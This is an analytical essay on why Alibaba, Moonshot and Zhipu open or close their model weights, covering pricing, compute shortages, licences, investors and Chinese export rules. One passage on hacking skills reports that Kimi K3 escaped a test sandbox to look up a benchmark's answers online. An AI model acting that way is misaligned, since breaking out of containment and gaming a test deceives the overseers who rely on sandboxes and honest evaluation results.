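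Alibaba priced the closed Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. It probably couldn't have charged much more, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download. Alibaba benefits from keeping Qwen4-Max closed because everyone who wants the model has to use Alibaba's own services. It may also have wanted to protect the design. Alibaba rebuilt three parts of the model's architecture, and the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Publishing the weights would have let hosts and competitors copy those savings.

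Alibaba could have had other motives. Stan reports that the launch emphasised safety, and that Alibaba had removed training data meant to make the model better at attacking computer systems. But removing that data would make the weights safer to publish. The company's talks with Chinese officials may also have played a part.

Whatever its motive, Alibaba closed its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, before reaching the frontier. The model came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12. Alibaba would have a much stronger reason to withhold the best model in the world. It would probably keep publishing smaller models and open the flagship only after another company had released a model about as good.

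## Moonshot AI: why Yang Zhilin's company opened Kimi

Moonshot AI began with closed models, opened them in 2025, and in 2026 published the weights of the two Kimi models that have come closest to the frontier. Joe Tsai's reasoning suggests that Moonshot would close its models before anyone else. He said that companies that only make models find it hard to earn money from open ones, and Moonshot has no cloud business, online shops or hedge fund to support it.

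### Yang's case for keeping users close

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, worked at Google Brain and Meta AI before he co-founded the company in 2023. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates an interview he gave to the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn in February 2024. Kimi was then a closed chatbot, best known for reading very long documents, and Yang wanted an AGI company to become the default way people use AI.

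Yang put a lot of weight on user data, and explained why by comparing two image generators. He said Midjourney, which people use through its own service, had done better than its base model alone would explain because it learned from its users. Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, was "too fragmented", he said, and had to rely on improvements to the base model. He presumably meant that Stable Diffusion's users run their own copies, so its developer learns little from them.

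He granted that this mattered less for language models, because each new base model made the data from users of the last one less useful, and a better base still brought larger gains than user data did. But he thought user data was bound to matter more eventually. If he was right, the disadvantage of publishing weights will grow, and it will be greatest for the company with the most popular model. DeepSeek's success with R1 showed how much a company could gain from a better base model, which Yang had already accepted, so it didn't refute his argument.

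Yang also said that AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars and that the business would have to generate the money, partly through advertising. He came closest to saying AGI should be shared when he predicted that in 50 years it would be a commodity, no different from electricity, though a few companies might dominate for the first five years. But a commodity need not be open or free, since people pay for electricity by the unit, much as they pay for tokens from a closed model.

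### "DeepSeek saved us"

Liu (2026), an independent writer who spent 100 hours inside Moonshot for the Chinese magazine Renwu (人物), reports that the company depended on advertising at the end of 2024. Liu puts the budget at tens of millions of yuan a month, far above the yearly figure Tiezhen Wang gave. On 24 December, young employees presented their marketing plans for the Lunar New Year at a meeting that lasted until about 4 a.m. A month later DeepSeek released R1, and the plans no longer mattered. At the annual staff meeting that followed, recruiters asked management what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek.

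An engineer whom Liu calls Alex said he had felt more excitement than fear. DeepSeek had shown that a little-known Chinese start-up could earn respect around the world by building a good enough model cheaply and in the open. "In a way, DeepSeek saved us," he said. Liu writes that Moonshot went from insisting on closed source to embracing open source, but that no outsider knows exactly what the founders discussed. Alex's remark is therefore weak evidence of Yang's reasons, though it is good evidence of the engineers' mood.

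According to a simpler explanation in the newsletter Interconnected, the first Kimi model was closed and did so poorly that the company decided to open later ones. This leaves out Kimi's early success. Liu recalls that in early 2024 Kimi was so popular that Chinese investors talked of "Kimi concept stocks", and The Wire China (2025) reports that it lost momentum only after DeepSeek became famous. Moonshot was trying to recover attention it had once had. Reporters saw the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025 the same way. Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025) said the company wanted to reclaim its position in the Chinese market, and Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, said it wanted fresh attention worldwide.

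Moonshot got that attention, and by March 2026 investors valued it at more than 120 billion yuan (about $16 billion). Recruiting seems to have become easier too, though openness may have had little to do with it. Liu reports that more than 100 people had joined through referrals in a year. One employee who turned down double her salary elsewhere said she liked the lack of bureaucracy.

Moonshot needs attention less now than it did then. Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times the month it launched, and Moonshot still released the weights. But much of the interest in K3 came from Moonshot's promise to release them, so breaking that promise would have damaged the reputation the company had just won.

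### What outsiders give back

Yang gave his own reason in a speech on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard, and that hardware makers often have to use them to prove their products have improved. A chip maker can't run such tests on a closed model. Moonshot benefits because chip makers who want good results will tune their chips for Kimi at their own expense, which should make Kimi cheaper to run.

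This reason would hold at the frontier, since chip makers would presumably rather test their hardware on the best model available, though last year's Kimi would serve them nearly as well if its design were similar. Yang's argument supports publishing some Kimi models regularly, but Moonshot could do that while keeping the newest one private.

Companies that build products on Kimi give back less. In early 2026 the US company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 to over a million daily users. Within hours, Tunguz writes, a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot replied, "This is the open model ecosystem we love to support." The reply was generous, since Moonshot has a coding product of its own, but Moonshot did gain something, because a leading US company had in effect vouched for its model. But K2's licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI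 Modified MIT 2025* classes as permissive, did not require anyone to share their improvements. If Moonshot had the best model in the world, that model would be its greatest advantage, and products like Composer would use it to compete with Moonshot.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to exaggerate how good the model is. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through the API before the weights came out, so *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) goes too far in saying that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's scores until then. But the weights let people confirm that the model gets its scores without hidden help from other software on Moonshot's servers, and that it hasn't changed since. A company in the lead would still find this useful, but closed US companies sell plenty of tokens without offering it.

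As for the belief that AGI should be shared, Moonshot AI used the heading "Advancing the Frontier of Open Intelligence" in its announcement of K3.1 Pro, but the phrase doesn't commit the company to anything. An employee whom Liu calls Ezra attributed all of Moonshot's changes of direction, including the one from closed to open, to its respect for facts. That is an attractive quality in a company, but it also means that Moonshot could close its models again if the facts changed.

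### Kimi K3 and the shortage of machines

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Fortune (2026) gives the date as 16 July, which it still was in the United States. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that K3 had narrowed the gap with the best closed US models to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. The blogger thezvi was less impressed, arguing in *On Kimi K3* that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice and that its preliminary score on an Epoch AI index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

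Some observers had already doubted that Chinese companies could keep publishing models this strong. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China gives two reasons in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Larger models cost more to train, so their developers need more revenue, and stronger models are more dangerous to release.

Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run short of computing capacity. It still released the weights on 27 July, as promised. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained the logic in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, and publishing a model lets them "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. This is Chan's explanation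 rather than Yang's, as Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The argument works when publishing the weights still leaves the company's own machines full, because publishing then costs it nothing. Suppose those machines can produce 100 million yuan's worth of tokens a month at the company's usual price, and customers want 400 million yuan's worth. If the model is closed, the company sells 100 million and turns the rest away. If it publishes the weights, it can still sell 100 million, and hosts can serve the other 300 million. If hosts also pay it 20% of their sales, it earns another 60 million.

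But a closed company could also raise its price. If customers would pay three times as much for everything the machines can produce, the company would earn 300 million yuan a month, compared with 160 million from publishing. Hosts would have to hand over two-thirds of their sales to make up the difference. Moonshot probably could not have tripled the price of K3. Its API cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5's, and few customers would have paid Fable's price for a weaker model. So when machines are scarce, publishing costs a company in third place almost nothing, but it can still cost the leader a lot, because a company with the best model could charge far more.

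Chan's argument is also a better reason for Moonshot to let other companies host K3 than to let everyone download it. A developer can let a few cloud companies run its model under contract and keep the weights from everybody else, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude through Amazon and Google. But Interconnected notes that some customers won't send sensitive data to a system that a Chinese company controls. Public weights let them run Kimi on their own machines. This reason for publishing doesn't depend on being behind, so it would probably still hold for a Chinese company at the frontier.

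### Free to use, but not to resell

Under the Kimi K3 licence, a business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. All of their revenue counts, so a large cloud company needs Moonshot's permission before it sells any access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects that Moonshot takes a share of revenue from the companies that host K3.

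Other users have much more freedom. Any company may run K3 internally without paying. It may also build K3 into a product, but a very large product has to display the model's name, as K2's licence also required. So a company like Cursor could probably build its next coding model on K3 without an agreement, though it might have to tell its customers that it had done so.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Terms for hosts |
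|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | Large businesses must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Separate agreement above $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own licence for the model |

On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Perhaps they couldn't run the model more cheaply than Moonshot, as Liang had told his investors about the companies hosting DeepSeek's models. But a fee to Moonshot would also have discouraged them from cutting prices, and one day of prices isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

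The new terms also carry a legal risk. Interconnected points out that the US government might struggle in court to stop companies from using a file that anyone can download, but could more easily forbid them to sign contracts with Moonshot. Moonshot accepted this risk to gain some control over hosts, so it presumably expects their business to be worth a lot.

In one year, Moonshot moved much closer to the frontier and took back the right that a leading company would least want to give away. It may also have had financial reasons. After K3's success, it told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi relays. Moonshot can now make its models less open without withholding any weights, by raising its fees or refusing to sign agreements with hosts.

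Moonshot has not tried to profit from delaying its open releases. It was the only seller of K3 for ten days and of K3.1 Pro for twelve, whereas Baidu kept Ernie 4.5 to itself for 106 days. The short delay for K3.1 Pro is more impressive because the model had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

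These quick releases might mean that Moonshot values openness even near the frontier. Its shortage of machines explains them just as well, because a company that can't serve its existing customers gains little from being the only seller. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, quick releases would be better evidence that it values openness, since it could have made the hosts' sales itself. Money from a listing could pay for more chips, though export controls would limit which ones Moonshot could buy. Until it has plenty, K3 is stronger evidence that openness suits a company short of computing power than that it would suit a leader.

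### Taking out some of the hacking skills

K3 also made danger, the second of Schaefer's reasons, more pressing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, scored K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. That was higher than the score of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In a simulated attack on a computer network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

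Moonshot responded to the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included.

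That is a small reduction. K3 solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so without the filtering, the extra training would have added about 57 percentage points, and the filtering removed fewer than 10. Most of the improvement probably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, so it started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had. A determined user could also try to put back what Moonshot left out.

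Moonshot's aim depends on what other open models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the published version did not. A modest cut was enough because DeepSeek had already released a model about as good at hacking.

A frontier model would probably be far ahead of every open model, so Moonshot would have to remove much more from it to meet the same standard. Finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, so customers would probably get a model that is worse at programming. If Beijing let it choose, Moonshot might then prefer to relax the standard, or to sell the full model through its API and publish a weaker one.

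## Zhipu (Z.ai): open weights from a listed company

DeepSeek and Moonshot are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zhipu has already done so. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising HK$4.17 billion at a valuation of HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion), according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). The listing required a prospectus, so readers can compare what Zhipu's executives say about openness in interviews with what the company was willing to put in a legal document.

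The fullest explanation of the policy comes from Zixuan Li, who is in charge of product strategy and the overseas API, rather than from chief executive Zhang Peng or founder Tang Jie. In late 2025, the hosts of ChinaTalk asked him in *The Z.ai Playbook* why so many Chinese companies had started publishing their models.

### Research first

Li began with research, calling contributing to academia Zhipu's "top priority". The company has close ties to a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and one of its early products, AMiner, was a search engine for papers and their authors. Many doctoral students help train GLM. Li said they treat it as their greatest achievement, and they can show a published model to anyone.

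This reason should hold at the frontier, since a student would be even prouder of the best model in the world. But Zhipu has not always acted as if research came first. When it released GLM-5 in February 2026, it disclosed few details of the model's design and training, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Researchers could study the weights and use slime, the training software Zhipu had also published, but they would have struggled to reproduce the work.

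### Customers who won't use a Chinese API

Li's second reason was that many US companies won't use an API from a Chinese company, because they need their data to stay in the United States. They will use GLM if they can get it from a US provider such as Fireworks or run it on their own chips. "I think it's necessary to be open right now," he said. One of the hosts, Nathan Lambert, said he couldn't sign up for such an API at the research institute where he works, though he does use Chinese models to help train his own.

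Zhipu has tried to reassure these customers in other ways. It runs its overseas service from Singapore and stores the data outside China. That is enough for some customers, since Li said the United States brings in half of Zhipu's overseas revenue. But in January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from US suppliers without a licence, and running the service from Singapore doesn't change that. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to buy tokens from Zhipu, but it probably makes cautious companies reluctant to sign a contract. Those companies can download a model under the MIT licence without signing anything with Zhipu.

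For the same reason, Zhipu would find it hard to sell a closed model through a few US cloud companies, as Anthropic does. As with Kimi, a better model wouldn't remove the distrust, so this reason should hold at the frontier better than most of the reasons Chinese executives have given.

Under the MIT licence, a US company that hosts GLM doesn't have to share its revenue with Zhipu. According to its prospectus, Zhipu earned 18.8 million yuan abroad in the first half of 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. Of that, 17.9 million came from installing models for customers in Malaysia and Singapore.

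Li wanted American users mainly for the fame they bring. He said that Chinese technology media closely follow what well-known Americans post about AI, and that Chinese businesses pay attention to a model's reputation abroad. A free model that impresses programmers in San Francisco can help Zhipu win a client in Beijing. However, a company with a leading model would need this help less, since people in China talk about ChatGPT and Claude even though both are closed.

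In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its flagship models, and Zhipu responded by announcing that it would release GLM-5.2 openly for developers worldwide, according to Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Shares Jump as US Curbs Anthropic AI Access*. (Zhipu's shares trade under the name Knowledge Atlas.) The order gave people in other countries a reason to distrust American APIs as well. A company in India or Brazil can keep using weights it has downloaded, whatever the US or Chinese government decides. This protection is more valuable when the model is better, so demand for open weights would grow as Zhipu neared the frontier, though Zhipu would still have to decide whether to release them.

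### "Expand the cake first"

Li said Zhipu had learned from DeepSeek. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn some money from its API. In his words, a company has to "expand the cake first", and only afterwards can it eat some.

Like Liang's remark that a strong ecosystem had to come first, this reasoning depends on timing. Publishing makes sense while few people use GLM and Zhipu needs the market to grow. Once the market is large, the same reasoning favors taking a larger share of it, and closing the next model is one way to do that.

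Zhipu already finds it hard to make money from models it gives away. Li said customers often ask why they should pay for its service when they can run the open version themselves. He answered that Zhipu has to offer more than the model, such as faster output and web search. It also sells programmers a flat-fee subscription, the GLM Coding Plan.

The prices at GLM-5's launch show why a flat fee helps. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, the API cost $1.00 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if Zhipu had already processed and stored them, and the cheapest subscription cost $27 a quarter. Li said one exchange with a coding agent may use a million tokens. If 90% of those are stored input and the rest new, the exchange costs $0.28 at API prices, excluding output. At that rate, $27 would pay for 96 exchanges a quarter, or about three every two working days. A programmer who does more than that, within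 the plan's limits, pays less by subscribing. A host that charges Zhipu's API prices can't win that customer, even though it has the same model.

The flat fee protects Zhipu less if it can raise its prices. AI Proem's *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, an interview with the company, sums up its pricing as "If Anthropic charges $200, we charge 200 yuan", which is about a seventh as much. If serving a subscriber costs Zhipu 100 yuan, for example, it charges twice its cost, and few hosts could undercut it. If GLM were good enough for Zhipu to charge $200 too, it would be charging about 14 times its cost, and even a host with ten times Zhipu's costs could undercut it. Li's method of earning money from an open model therefore works best for a company that can't charge much.

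### Models on the customer's own machines

Many Chinese organisations won't use anyone's API. Li said some can't send their data even to Zhipu or Alibaba, so they need a model that runs on their own chips. These customers have provided most of Zhipu's income. The prospectus gives these figures, in millions of yuan.

| Period | Installed on customers' machines | Cloud (API and subscriptions) | Installed share |
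|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54.8 | 2.6 | 95.5% |
| 2023 | 112.6 | 11.9 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 263.9 | 48.5 | 84.5% |
| First half of 2025 | 161.8 | 29.1 | 84.8% |

In the first half of 2025, 95 organisations paid Zhipu an average of 1.7 million yuan each for installations. The 3,061 organisations that used the cloud service paid an average of less than 10,000 yuan each. An installation can include computing power and the work of fitting the model to the customer's needs, so a free download replaces only part of what Zhipu sells.

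Zhipu could afford to publish GLM-4.5 in July 2025 because it had very little API income to lose. Its cloud revenue fell slightly in the first half of that year, from 30.4 million yuan in the second half of 2024, although customers' daily token use in June 2025 rose to 23 times its December 2024 level.

Zhipu may not need open weights to win installation customers. Its income from installations more than doubled in 2024, when its flagship model was closed. A company can put a closed model on a client's machines under a contract that forbids copying. Zhipu may even lose some of this work by publishing the weights, because a competitor can then install the model for the same client. Li said this had happened to DeepSeek, whose models other companies install for Chinese businesses. He presented installation customers as part of the market and did not claim they were a reason to publish.

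### What Zhipu told investors about openness

In the prospectus, Zhipu calls open source "a key catalyst for the vitality of our ecosystem". It says it was the first Chinese AI company to open its own large models, and reports more than 50 open models and 45 million downloads by June 2025. The benefits it describes are influence, a global brand and "mindshare among our customers". Unlike Li, Zhipu doesn't call openness necessary, and its description of the benefits leaves out his point that foreign companies reject Chinese APIs.

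In its prospectus, Zhipu also makes its history sound more consistent than Li did. It writes that it has "broadly open-sourced" its models, which is true even though its 2024 flagship was closed. An investor who read only the prospectus might think Zhipu had followed one policy since 2022, when it had changed its policy on its best model within the past year.

The prospectus lists openness as one of the company's strengths. Zhipu's three strategies for the future are to improve its research, improve the platform through which it sells models, and attract talented people. None of them is to keep publishing weights. Zhipu never promised to do so, so it had no need to reserve the right to stop. The prospectus also includes the usual statement that the company's plans may change and that it has no duty to update them.

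Zhipu's long list of risk factors includes shortages of computing power, export controls, competitors who might copy its technology, and even landlords who may not own the offices it rents. It does not warn that customers might use a free copy of GLM instead of paying. Perhaps its directors thought this mattered little while installations brought in 85% of revenue. That would have been reasonable in 2025, but it will become less so as Zhipu sells more tokens.

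Two of Zhipu's plans fit awkwardly with open weights. Zhipu told investors that it would offer cheap plans with limited access to its most demanding models, so that clients who need the best performance would choose plans with higher margins. But if another company can host the best model too, those clients may go there instead. Zhipu also said that it improves its models by learning how customers use its platform, but it learns nothing from customers who run a downloaded copy themselves. Yang Zhilin saw the same disadvantage in Stable Diffusion.

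### The first months as a listed company

Zhipu launched its next flagship, GLM-5, on 11 February 2026, a month after the listing, and claimed it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 at coding (Reuters, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5*). By the next day the weights were available under the MIT licence, according to Stock News' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Releases GLM-5 as Open Source, Upgrades GLM Coding Plan*. This matched Li's earlier statement to ChinaTalk that Zhipu publishes a model within a few hours of finishing it. He would have liked a week to prepare Zhipu's partners, but the company regarded the open release as the main event.

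Zhipu didn't keep to this with GLM-5.1. In early April the weights of GLM-5.1, GLM-5-Turbo and GLM-5V-Turbo were still unavailable, according to AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026). On 7 April, High Capacity's podcast episode *Z.ai* (2026) described GLM-5.1 as Zhipu's newest flagship, so the company was holding back its best model.

| Model | Launch or announcement | Weights |
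|---|---|---|
| 2024 flagship | 2024 | Closed |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | Published at launch, MIT licence |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Published by 12 February, MIT licence |
| GLM-5-Turbo and GLM-5V-Turbo | By early April 2026 | Not yet published in early April |
| GLM-5.1 | By early April 2026 | Not yet published in early April |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Published |

AI Productivity reported that MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi, like Zhipu, were holding back models, and that all four said they needed more time to refine them. It suggested that regulators might have given them guidance, or that the companies might have decided to stop giving away their flagships, either separately or together. The article is unsigned and offers no direct evidence for any of these explanations. It also doesn't mention that all four companies were publicly traded, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, which it doesn't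 include in the group, were not. Four companies in one spring can't prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if public investors made companies slower to publish their models.

If Zhipu had decided to stop opening its flagships, it soon changed its mind. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and that it became the best open model and rivalled the leading closed ones at long autonomous tasks. The delay with GLM-5.1 still shows how a listed company could keep its reputation for openness while getting some of the benefits of being closed. As with Baidu's wait before publishing Ernie 4.5, those benefits would be far larger for a company in the lead.

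Zhipu may also gain an advantage over other companies hosting GLM by keeping its Turbo models closed. Li had said that Zhipu needed faster output than those companies. If the Turbo models are faster versions of GLM-5, as the name suggests, Zhipu can offer that speed exclusively while its main model remains free.

### What shareholders have rewarded so far

Public investors haven't obviously objected to Zhipu's openness. Its shares jumped in June when the US government restricted Anthropic and Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and several banks raised their ratings. Investors and banks were probably reacting more to Anthropic's trouble than to the free weights, but having an open model let Zhipu immediately pursue the customers Anthropic had lost. Shareholders have little reason to complain about Zhipu giving its models away as long as news like this raises the share price.

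They may become less patient if Zhipu runs short of money. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.59 billion yuan on research, more than eight times its revenue, and its operations used 1.33 billion yuan in cash. At that rate the money from the listing would last about 17 months. The founders and their allies also have less protection than Liang at DeepSeek. Together they held 33% of the shares before the listing and about 30% afterwards, so other shareholders could outvote them.

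Zhipu has also chosen a market in which the best model can command an especially high price. Two days after the listing, Tang Jie told a panel of Chinese model builders, translated in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), that Zhipu had bet everything on coding in early 2025. He didn't explain why it publishes its models. Another panellist, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, expected business customers to pay only for the best model. In his example, the best model gets nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks right and a weaker one gets five. With the weaker model, the engineer has to find and fix five mistakes instead of one, and the employer will gladly pay extra to avoid that.

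Tang said that the gap between Chinese and American companies "may not have narrowed". So far, Zhipu has given away coding models that most customers would have considered second best. If it built the best one, shareholders who had been content with openness could see in every quarterly report how much Anthropic was earning from the same customers. Zhipu would still need open weights to reach foreigners who distrust its API, but it could release an older model for them.

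## The Chinese government's say over what is released

Zhipu may not get to choose which models it offers overseas. In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met with Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If the government objects, a company's leader could have to break even a sincere promise to publish a model.

### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu

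Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July, citing three people familiar with them. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the story, reports that the Commerce Ministry led the talks and officials from the state planning agency attended. Two of the sources said the limits on overseas access under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. One source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

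The sources were anonymous, and neither the companies nor the two government bodies answered Reuters' questions. But Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were still consulting the same three companies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says the discussions included whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' weights at all.

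Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity professionals, to exploit flaws in Chinese software. The US government had just shown that it could decide who used such a model. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power. At the time, China's rules gave regulators no standard way to block a model before its release.

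Even so, a company could hardly have ignored them. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and the authorities were investigating Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad. A developer that left China to keep control over its releases could expect similar trouble.

### A legal scholar's three tiers

Reuters reported a proposal from a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, which hints at what the limits might look like. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes the proposal to Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork with a regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would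 generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within strict limits, which Reuters describes as restricting it to domestic use.

An academic made this suggestion, and a summary of it in an official court journal doesn't make it policy. As of August, Cheung and Wang found that the idea was gaining support but had not entered legislation. A commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV had explained the same reasoning to ordinary readers in late July.

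Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the part about vulnerabilities would rule out almost every good coding model, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

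Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping said in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The conference had opened just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Some observers concluded from the speech that the matter was settled.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Xi's support for "open source and openness" does not commit the government to open weights. Openness was part of the first of four views Xi offered on AI, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and covers more than publishing weights. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has yet to decide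 how to balance them.

Xi also called for better safeguards against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was the first time he was known to have raised that risk specifically about AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in the same forum that officials had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but began to take it more seriously as the gap closed. If Lu is right, officials' tolerance of open weights may also depend on Chinese models being behind.

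### Why Beijing has let the models out

Webster is sure that the government can stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He argues that officials therefore did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Without a standard procedure for reviewing models, perhaps nobody had the job of objecting. But that seems unlikely for K3, since Moonshot announced it more than a week before publishing the weights, when the Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits.

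The government also had good reasons to allow the release of these models. Webster points out that they spread the use of Chinese technology around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut the high prices of US companies. Openness helps with diplomacy too. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city, and China can offer its members models they can run themselves. Chatham House warns that restricting downloads would make Chinese models less appealing abroad.

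Cheung and Wang add a security reason. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. But the government could get the same benefit without releasing the weights publicly, by having a developer give them only to approved Chinese users, as long as none of those users leaked them.

Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks could well persuade officials to tighten control over releases. Trivium China says that if a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best US models could use it to attack China, and others could use it to attack third countries, which would then blame China. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with powerful models, because the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese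 citizens online has to get past identity checks and surveillance.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing models is not yet a worry, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest ones on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the computing power, already has better models. This argument holds only while China is behind. If a Chinese company built the best model in the world, US companies and agencies would gain the most from downloading it, since they have the machines to run it.

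### The export rules of October 2026

In the government's main decision since then, the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

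*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) relays the thresholds for large models from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to CCTV. The limits apply to a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. A small, efficient model from a company in twentieth place could avoid all three thresholds, but the world's most capable model would be covered whatever its size.

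For now, the draft is lenient toward open weights. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft exempts models already published and that future open releases can get an automatic licence. The Commerce Ministry told Xinhua that companies would generally be able to export as soon as they had filed. They would not need a technology export licence to offer a restricted model abroad through an API or app. These rules are much milder than the limits on access that Reuters' sources described in July.

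The draft even gives some companies a new reason to publish their models. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as a technology export, and the ministry did not promise automatic approval for that. Zhipu earned nearly all its foreign income in early 2025 from such installations in Malaysia and Singapore. If its next flagship crosses one of the thresholds, Zhipu may find it easier to release the model openly than to install it for a client in Malaysia.

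Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" within a week of the announcement. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the threshold, on 4 November. Moonshot had announced that release date a week after registration began, so it had presumably registered already or was confident that it could.

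In July, regulators had no standard way to stop a release. If the draft becomes final, they will have one, even though licences would be granted automatically. Developers will have to file before publishing a leading model, and to block a release, officials would only have to stop approving some models automatically.

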